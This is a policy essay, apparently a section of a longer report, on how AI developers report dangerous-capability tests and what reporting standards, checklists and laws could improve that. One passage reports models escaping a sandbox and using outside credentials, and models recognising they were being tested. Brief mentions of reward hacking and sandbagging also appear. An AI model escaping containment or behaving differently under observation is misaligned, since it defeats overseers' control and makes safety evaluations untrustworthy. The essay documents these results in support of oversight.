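The figure for disagreement sounds alarming, but it rests on only 181 groups. Among all the pairs with results from several parties, just 7.2% showed a gap above the threshold. The two percentages differ so much probably because most of those pairs have no two scores on the same measure. Reuel and colleagues also use one threshold for every benchmark and make no allowance for chance. Suppose two organisations test the same model on the same 100 questions, and it has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly on any attempt. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

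√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.065,

or 6.5 percentage points, and they would differ by more than five points about 40% of the time even with identical setups. With 1,000 questions, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Chance therefore accounts for some of the disagreements on small benchmarks, but hardly any on large ones.

Anthropic's virology scores show how much a result can change within one company. When Anthropic updated its version of the test in 2026, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, and it may be right, but a reader who had only one version of the scores couldn't have known how easily the ranking could change.

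Most benchmarks in the collection test general abilities such as mathematics, coding or knowledge. Dangerous capability tests probably differ for several reasons, the first being who reports them. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. The low safety figure offers little reassurance, because a collection of public results will contain few of the private tests that matter most for weapons. For example, only Anthropic and its contractors could have put the 33 bioweapons questions from the Claude Opus 4 report on a leaderboard.

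Developers also want high scores on general benchmarks and low ones on weapons tests, so when a report leaves out the setup, the general scores may be too high and the weapons scores too low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. The two kinds of test can involve similar skills, since the same page promotes Astra's ability to interpret biological data.

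Developers also explain dangerous capability tests far more fully than leaderboard results. A leaderboard entry may be only a name and a number, whereas Anthropic gives its reasons for using each of its two newest biology tests. The 10.7% figure for documentation would therefore be a poor estimate of how well frontier developers describe their weapons tests.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers a different subject but provides better evidence about what happens over several years. It examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 sources from after release, most of them independent, for coverage of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind data and moderation. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial,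 and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they couldn't report where a model's data came from or what its training cost, because only the developer knows.

The original proposal for model cards was about unequal error rates and included worked examples, yet developers have gradually put less about bias in their model cards. This suggests that examples and templates are not enough to improve reporting.

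The decline doesn't show that reporting on weapons tests will also decline. Companies may have moved their attention from bias to catastrophic risk, which the study excluded. The researchers learned from interviews with developers that disclosure on social impact often had low priority unless it helped a company sell its product or comply with regulation. Governments are much more interested in biological weapons than in the pay of content moderators, so companies have at least a regulatory reason to report on weapons tests.

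### What checklists achieved in medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers have had a reporting checklist for randomised trials since 1996. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what a paper should disclose, such as how the researchers chose the number of patients and assigned patients to treatments. Like STREAM, it concerns the report, not the quality of the study. Many medical journals have endorsed it, so researchers can compare them with journals that haven't.

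Turner, Shamseer and colleagues' 2012 Cochrane review, *Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the Completeness of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials*, compared journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't, combining 50 evaluations that covered more than 16,000 trials. Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest effect was on allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Papers in endorsing journals described it adequately 45% of the time, compared with 22% for other journals. When the evaluations were pooled, papers in endorsing journals were an estimated 1.81 times as likely to do so (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). They were also 1.61 times as likely to include a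 sample size calculation.

These gains are useful, but more than half of the trials in endorsing journals still lack an adequate account of a basic safeguard. Some of the gain may not be due to CONSORT, because journals that endorse a standard probably have more careful editors to begin with.

A journal's endorsement of a reporting guideline can range from a line in its instructions for authors to editors sending papers back. *Effect of Editors' Implementation of CONSORT Guidelines on the Reporting of Abstracts in High Impact Medical Journals* (Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues, 2012) compared these approaches using 955 abstracts from five leading journals, published before and after a version of CONSORT for abstracts came out. In the two journals that actively enforced the guidelines, abstracts included an average of 5.41 of nine items after 23 months, 53% more than the earlier trend predicted.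 The journals that only mentioned the guidelines, or didn't mention them, showed no such improvement.

An experiment with animal research supports the same conclusion. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance with the ARRIVE Guidelines*, randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal PLOS ONE. Half of the authors had to complete a checklist for reporting animal studies, without stricter checks by editors, and the others submitted as usual. None of the accepted papers in either group complied fully with the guidelines. The checklist clearly improved only one item, the reporting of how the animals were kept, which rose from 52% to 74% of papers.

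This is the most worrying result for STREAM because only this study assigned the checklist at random. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the animal checklist was long, and researchers had usually finished their experiments before they saw it. Many may have first seen it on the day they submitted. An AI developer can read STREAM before running a test, so it can still record what it will need to report.

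Machine-learning conferences have had more success, at least by their authors' own account. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that expected, but did not require, authors to share the code for accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reported that the share of papers with code rose from less than half the year before to nearly 75%. Because the conference introduced the checklist and the policy together, nobody can tell how much the checklist contributed. Authors could also satisfy the checklist without doing what its designers wanted. For example, 36% judged that error bars didn't apply to their results.

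At language technology conferences, authors had a direct reason to disclose. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to a reproducibility checklist and found that reporting of settings and summary statistics increased after the checklist was introduced. Papers whose authors answered "yes" to more questions were also more likely to be accepted. This link may be partly because better researchers do more of what the checklist asks, but authors had little reason to fear that a full answer would count against them.

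Large reporting gaps remain even in peer-reviewed papers. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers published between 2023 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts, and used a language model to help analyse more than 1,800 others, with both sets peer-reviewed. Using 20 criteria, they found widespread under-reporting of what the judges measured, who they were and how to interpret their judgements. These topics are close to STREAM's questions about human graders.

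In each of these fields, an editor or reviewer can refuse authors something they need. An AI developer publishes its model report on its own website when it chooses. The closest comparison is therefore with the journals that recommended CONSORT without requiring it, and reporting in those journals improved little.

### Why a company might disclose more, or less

Reputation gives developers some reason to improve. Fortune pointed out that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro still hadn't appeared a week after a company spokesperson had called it "forthcoming", and Google's later reports have been much fuller. Specialist readers also reward honesty. thezvi praised OpenAI for acknowledging that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, and within the same month accused Anthropic of misleading readers about a similar threshold.

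Economists have a well-known argument that pressure of this kind should be enough. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can easily prove how good their product is, buyers become suspicious of those who don't. Suppose five developers test their models with different degrees of care, rated from 1 to 5. If none of them discloses anything, readers assume an average of 3, so the developers rated 4 and 5 gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer rated 3 now gains by disclosing too. That lowers the average of the silent developers to 1.5, which gives the developer rated 2 a reason to disclose and leaves only the developer rated 1 with nothing to gain.

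The argument works only if readers notice what is missing and assume the worst. Few people who read a launch announcement know that a virology score should come with an expert baseline, and fewer still will think less of a company for omitting it. STREAM could help by showing readers what to look for, which might matter more than its guidance to developers on what to write. The argument also requires disclosure to take almost no effort, but developers have to write these documents under severe time pressure.

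Anthropic published system cards for new flagship models in June, September and November 2026. Two days after releasing the June card, it had to correct errors including the wrong model name in several figures and the wrong effort setting for the model's best result on one benchmark. Small errors are unsurprising in a document of that length, and Anthropic deserves credit for listing them. But a team with so little time between releases will probably put off anything that nobody has demanded. A checklist could save some time, because staff could record details such as the number of questions or the token limit while running a test instead of searching for them just before launch. Reusing old text also saves time, though companies may be tempted to refer readers to an earlier card instead.

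Developers also face too few consequences for publishing nothing. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a technical safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". A company that can decide which models need a report can avoid the hardest disclosures altogether, while one that publishes a 200-page report gives critics more material to quote.

Companies find bad results easier to publish when they have better ones to put beside them. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment), and a model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with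 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The older models' figures are alarming by themselves, but they make the new model look good by comparison. OpenAI similarly presents safety results for GPT-6 Astra as improvements on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also disclosed a finding that undermines its comparison. Its newest models suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, so some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could come from models recognising the test.

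Careful work on dangerous capability tests can make a developer look worse. Suppose two developers have equally capable models. The first spends three weeks on elicitation and reports a score of 58% on a weapons-related test, while the second spends an afternoon and reports 45%. If neither describes its effort, the second appears to have the safer model. Even if the first described its work, readers would still have to guess how hard the second had tried.

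## What a common reporting practice would require

A developer that describes a thorough weapons test can look more dangerous than one that describes a hasty test vaguely. Much of this penalty for candour would disappear if every developer reported the same things. For that to happen, people would have to agree on the minimum content and on a format that busy staff will fill in. Some organisation would also have to keep the standard up to date, and developers would need a reason to comply.

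### Agreed minimum content

The broadest attempt at agreement so far is a Delphi study by Evals-Consensus, a project on evaluation practice. In a Delphi study, panel members rate proposals anonymously, see how the others voted, and rate them again, so they can change their minds without embarrassment. The 121 participants came from four groups and reached consensus on 27 of 32 practices. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the project also held a public consultation, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting the resulting guidance.

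The value of this agreement depends on the threshold for consensus and on who took part. Suppose the four groups had about 30 members each, 121 in total, and one group was made up of developers. If a practice needed 75% support, a common threshold in Delphi studies, it would need 91 votes. The other three groups have 91 members, so a practice could pass even if every developer opposed it. A study meant to change what developers do should therefore publish the level of support within each group. Self-selection is another concern. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) invited readers to volunteer for the panel, and people who volunteer for a study on standards probably like standards more than most people do.

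The study drew on a list of practices published by Reuel and colleagues, who had extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and grouped them by evaluation stage. David Manheim, the consensus project's head of methodology, co-wrote the paper containing the list, so the list and the study are not two independent endorsements.

Much of the list is also in STREAM, including the threat model, the human comparison and checks on AI graders. The list also fills some of STREAM's gaps by covering how evaluators detected scoring shortcuts and deliberate underperformance, and whether the model recognised the test. The largest additions apply before anyone sees a result. Evaluators should publicly register the design before building the test, record how well they expect the model to do, and later explain any departure from the plan. They should also state which results would lead to which decision,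 such as not releasing the model.

The list describes good practice well, but it is far too long to serve as a minimum. It has more than 80 items, while STREAM usually applies between 19 and 23 criteria to a test. A team that releases a flagship model every two or three months won't write 80 careful answers for each of a dozen tests. The minimum should probably cover only what readers need to interpret a score: the version tested and its safeguards, the number and format of the questions, the score and its margin of error, the human baseline, the elicitation effort, and any threshold and the date the developer chose it.

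Developers and governments already agree on part of this. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for assessments to disclose the system tested, the harness and tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Government institutes reached similar conclusions at a meeting in late 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators state their objectives, justify their methods, give uncertainty estimates, and describe each test and its elicitation separately. It also recommends making the main findings clear to non-specialists, which STREAM doesn't require.

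There is less agreement about what a result means. STREAM's criteria begin with the threat model, but the people at that meeting, who included members of the AI industry, left open whether evaluations should use one. They pointed out that some evaluations, such as tests on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. NAAIMES, the same government network, later left interpretation out of its best-practice document. OpenAI's list of disclosures omits thresholds and human baselines. These are among the disclosures most likely to embarrass a developer, because a reader who knows the threshold can see when a model has crossed it.

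### A usable format

STREAM's template is three pages of prose with blanks to fill in. The main alternative is a machine-readable record, and the best-developed version is Every Eval Ever, a shared format for evaluation results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the kind of problem this format addresses. A lengthy investigation into inconsistent results found that the testers had used different harnesses.

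Every Eval Ever stores each set of results as one JSON document, a text file with named fields that software can read. The fields include temperature, maximum answer length, prompt template, reasoning setting, and whether the developer, an outsider or both ran the test. Evaluators can also add the model's answer to each question. Converters create the records from the output of popular testing tools. According to the abstract on the website of MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in June 2026.

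A shortened score can omit which part of a benchmark was tested and who reported the result. Reuel and colleagues give the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", which a reader might take to cover the whole of a well-known mathematics benchmark. In the full record, the score is the accuracy on one part, "advanced-math", of a smaller version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

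The same can be done for the 2025 virology test. The bare result is "o3 scored 59%". With the details from OpenAI's report, the record would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | o3 |
| Who ran the test | The developer |
| Questions | 350, from an early version of the test |
| Answer format | Pick one answer |
| Score | 59% |
| Margin of error | Not labelled (about 5 points either way, judging by the number of questions) |
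| Human baseline | Average of 40%, with no description of the participants |
| Elicitation | General description only |
| Sample question | None |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not published |

The gaps are much easier to notice in this table than in a paragraph. Readers can also see that the 59% shouldn't be compared with the experts' 22.1%, which comes from the harder format.

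But such a record can't replace prose. When Reuel and colleagues compared reporting tools, they classed Every Eval Ever as a format for data about test runs, which doesn't cover why a test matters or what the developer concluded from it. Developers still need a few sentences to describe a threat model, or to explain how ten mixed results led to a release decision. The converters also help only when a testing tool has produced a log, so they would be little use for an uplift trial in which people spend two days writing plans. And for ChemBio tests, evaluators would have to leave out the answers to individual questions, since those are often the hazardous part.

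Software should fill in the settings, and people should write the explanation. Recording the settings automatically would reduce copying errors, such as the wrong effort setting that Anthropic corrected in its June 2026 system card.

Deciding how rigid the template should be is harder. The government network considers report templates effective, but participants at its meeting couldn't agree on how flexible the templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. A form designed for multiple-choice questions will have fields that don't apply to a test of safeguards. But if the form is too loose, developers can skip whatever is inconvenient. Reuel and colleagues made their system permissive because they think a partly completed record is still useful. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but less so for a document that justifies releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon.

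One solution is a short set of core items for every evaluation, with additional sections for particular types. For each item left blank, developers would also have to say whether it doesn't apply, they didn't do the work, or they are withholding the answer. If they are withholding it, they would have to say who has seen it. In the 2025 reports, readers often couldn't tell which reason applied.

*AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes plans for a reporting template close to this core. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, convenes the group with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. The planned template has common fields for an evaluation's objective, the system tested, the procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations and the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. The group's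 work covers capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies. STREAM's scored criteria leave out two of these.

NTI also warns that good reporting can show that two evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but it can't show that their methods measure the same ability. For example, two models scored about the same on one of the benchmarks ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench but very differently on the other. If the published evidence doesn't support a comparison, the group intends to say so and identify what further study is needed.

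### An organisation to keep the standard current

STREAM has apparently not changed since August 2025, although agents and cyberattacks have since become central to release decisions. Several organisations could maintain a standard, and each has a weakness:

| Candidate | Independence from developers | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Low, since developers are its members | Fairly fast | Leading developers, mostly American |
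| AI Evaluator Forum | Fairly high, though its members need developers' cooperation | Fairly fast | Evaluators, with no authority over developers |
| Government network | High, though the institutes also need developers' cooperation | Over half a year from workshop to guidance | Nine countries and the European Union, but not China |
| Formal standards bodies | Mixed, since companies help write the standards | Usually years | Worldwide |
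| NTI's working group | Hard to judge, since the membership is secret | Unproven | Evaluators in China, the EU, Britain and the US, for biology only |

The industry forum knows best what developers can realistically publish. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is the fourth in a series of technical reports on how companies implement their safety frameworks. But if the forum set the reporting practice, its members would be deciding how much they themselves have to disclose. They might well agree to report confidence intervals, which would be a small burden, but never agree to report the evidence that would have changed a conclusion.

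The AI Evaluator Forum can set conditions for its own members but can't make a developer publish anything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, including METR, SecureBio, RAND and a Princeton University group, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the forum's AEF-1 standard. Such an endorsement may be the quickest way for a private standard to gain official weight, because the regulator doesn't have to write its own.

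The government network has the most authority of the three, and its members have no product to sell, but its pace is a drawback. It held workshops in late 2025, published a list of agreed principles before a summit in February 2026, and completed its first detailed guidance in July. That is quick for ten governments, but the guidance did not cover agents.

Formal standards bodies are slower still, but courts, regulators and buyers know how to use their standards. The main one for AI is a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (SC 42). OpenAI takes part in it and helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. A company that helps write both the standards and the criteria has a good deal of influence over how it is assessed.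 *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a working paper written with RAND's support, already proposed a dedicated public body for the European Union.

NTI's group brings Chinese and Western evaluators into direct contact, which matters because a standard that only Western developers follow would leave out many of the best open-weight models. To make this possible, the group has accepted tight restrictions. Participants may discuss only public information, and may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards or biological protocols. Meetings are invitation-only, nobody may attribute remarks to a participant, and the group won't audit companies or certify evaluations. These rules probably help people from rival countries speak frankly. But they also prevent outsiders from checking whether developers dominate the group, even though the project is about transparent reporting.

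The candidates could share the work. The government network looks best suited to maintaining the short core, which should change slowly. Specialist evaluators could maintain the sections for particular tests, as SecureBio could for virology. A separate organisation could check who complies. Guidelight AI Standards, which the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes as new, plans to assess companies' practices and publish the results.

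Developers could start sooner without any of these bodies. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that they agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and co-sign a joint report with results for current and retired models. This would be useful practice, though secrecy matters least for public benchmarks.

### A reason to comply

Laws and pledges now cover much of the industry, but a duty to publish and a duty to report to a regulator have different benefits. If a developer publishes its methods, anyone can find a mistake in them, as Righetti did with OpenAI's early tests. A regulator can see material that would be dangerous to publish, but the public has to trust that the regulator's staff have read it carefully.

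| Measure | What the public gets | What the government gets | Outside evaluators | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks | The full model report | Required, with exceptions | Voluntary to sign, but the law behind it is binding |
| California's SB 53 | A report summarising risk assessments and their results | Summaries of risks from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | Developers must disclose how far they were involved | In force since January 2026 |
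| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Reports of serious incidents | Much the same as in California | Signed, and due to take effect in January 2027 |
| June 2026 executive order | Nothing specified | Early access to the most powerful models | None specified | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | An external auditor by 31 December | Voluntary |

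**The European Union** asks for the most detail. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Following the Code of Practice is one way to show they have done this. Developers who sign it send the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

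Those two items closely resemble the two that all three reports in the 2025 comparison lacked, a sample question and the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion. European officials may therefore already receive details that the public can't see, which weakens the argument that such details are too much work to prepare. The need for secrecy could still justify withholding some of them, but a company that has already written down what would change its conclusion could usually publish at least an outline.

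The Code also requires independent outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception could become important while biosecurity evaluators are scarce.

California's SB 53 puts more emphasis on publication. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can satisfy the last requirement by stating that none were. The law doesn't specify margins of error, question counts or human baselines, so a report could comply and still be nearly impossible to interpret.

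Two less prominent provisions may do more to improve reporting. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A common template would make this prohibition easier to enforce, because it is much easier to prove that a number in a labelled field is false than that a report's tone is misleading. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about the price of two or three basic audits.

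As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

The state laws face opposition in Washington. Edwards (2026), in *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*, describes an executive order in which President Trump directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed federal agencies to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard. Such a standard could be a good place to require the minimum content, or it could replace the state requirements with weaker ones.

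The US federal government has so far relied on requests. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that, under a June 2026 order, the government asks developers to submit their most powerful models for a security review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just over the 20 in Charnock and colleagues' lowest level of access for evaluators. The government uses a classified benchmarking process focused on cyberattack abilities to decide which models the order covers, so the order will add little to what the public can read.

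The White House accord of September 2026 goes further on outside checks. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the six companies that signed the one-page accord committed to four layers of controls and audits, including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the accord seems to have no legal force and that the new federal task force has no assigned role in enforcing it.

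CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

A company can hire an auditor in four weeks but can't complete an audit in that time, since even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes weeks to a few months. The announced deadlines also don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, nor do they specify what the auditors should examine. All six companies are about to negotiate contracts with auditors, so this would be a convenient time to adopt a common reporting practice. They could write the same short list of disclosures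 into each contract, along with the auditor's right to publish its own conclusions.

**Scientific publishers** could apply pressure of a different kind. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the machine-learning conference to demand more from papers that argue a powerful model is safe enough to release, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. A plain benchmark score wouldn't count unless the paper used it to support such a conclusion. Authors would list each safety claim with its scope, the material needed to check it, and one of three levels of disclosure:

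| Level | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, marking rules and model version, enough to rerun the test | An ordinary scientific finding |
| Controlled | The same kind of material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary and reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified finding |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why nobody outside can check the evidence | Background information only |

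Reviewers could challenge the choice of level, so authors couldn't simply declare everything too dangerous to share. The best idea here is that withholding details limits how strong a claim a developer can make. Without an outside check, Anthropic could mention its result on its 33 private bioweapons questions but couldn't rely on it to show that a model was below a threshold. STREAM, by contrast, deducts credit for unverified omissions but doesn't limit what a developer may conclude.

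The proposal's main weakness is its limited reach, since developers don't need a conference's approval to publish a model report. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that system cards cite research from NeurIPS and that governments treat peer-reviewed work as evidence, so stricter review would improve the material others rely on. They are right, but this effect is indirect, and a company that finds the rules too demanding can leave the safety claim out of the paper and put it in the system card. Regulators could close this gap by applying the same rule to the reports they receive.

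### Whether a fixed standard would become a box-ticking exercise

A document can satisfy every item on a checklist without informing its readers. The weak results of the animal research checklist support this worry, as does the number of NeurIPS authors who decided that error bars didn't apply to their papers. A legal requirement might make the problem worse, because a company's lawyers would look for the least informative answer that still complied.

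The wording of the items makes some difference. A developer can answer "Describe your quality assurance" with general reassurance, but "How many of the 48 questions did the model refuse?" requires a number that someone with the logs can check.

Spot checks would help more. Suppose a record has 30 fields, three of them false, and an auditor with access to the logs checks five at random. The chance of finding at least one false entry is

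1 − (25 × 24 × 23) ÷ (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.43.

A company might take that risk for one release, but if it released four models a year and did the same each time, the chance of getting caught at least once would be about 90%. The auditor would need to check only 20 fields a year, which should be feasible even with few qualified people. Experts would still have to read the prose sections, because these can mislead without containing a false statement.

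A standard can also go out of date. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports on an analysis of 60 language model benchmarks, which found that half were saturated and that saturation was more common among older benchmarks. A standard that named particular tests would soon require developers to run tests that no longer distinguish between models. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of training.

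Facts about a test stay relevant much longer than items written for one kind of system. Readers needed the number of questions and the margin of error in 2018 and still need them now, whereas STREAM has no criterion for reward hacking. This is a good reason to keep the core short and put everything else in sections that specialists can revise.

The opposite approach is to write a requirement so general that it never goes out of date, such as the AI Act's phrase about the state of the art. But neither developers nor their critics can tell from that phrase whether a report must include a sample question. Lawmakers could instead require developers to follow the current version of a named standard. Whoever maintained that standard would then have real power over companies, and the companies would have a strong reason to take part in the meetings where it is revised.

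Frequent revision is also a problem, since readers can't follow a trend if the fields change with every release. The keeper could limit this by revising the specialist sections once a year and asking developers to report under both versions for one release after each change. It could also revise a section early if a new type of failure turns up, as reward hacking did.
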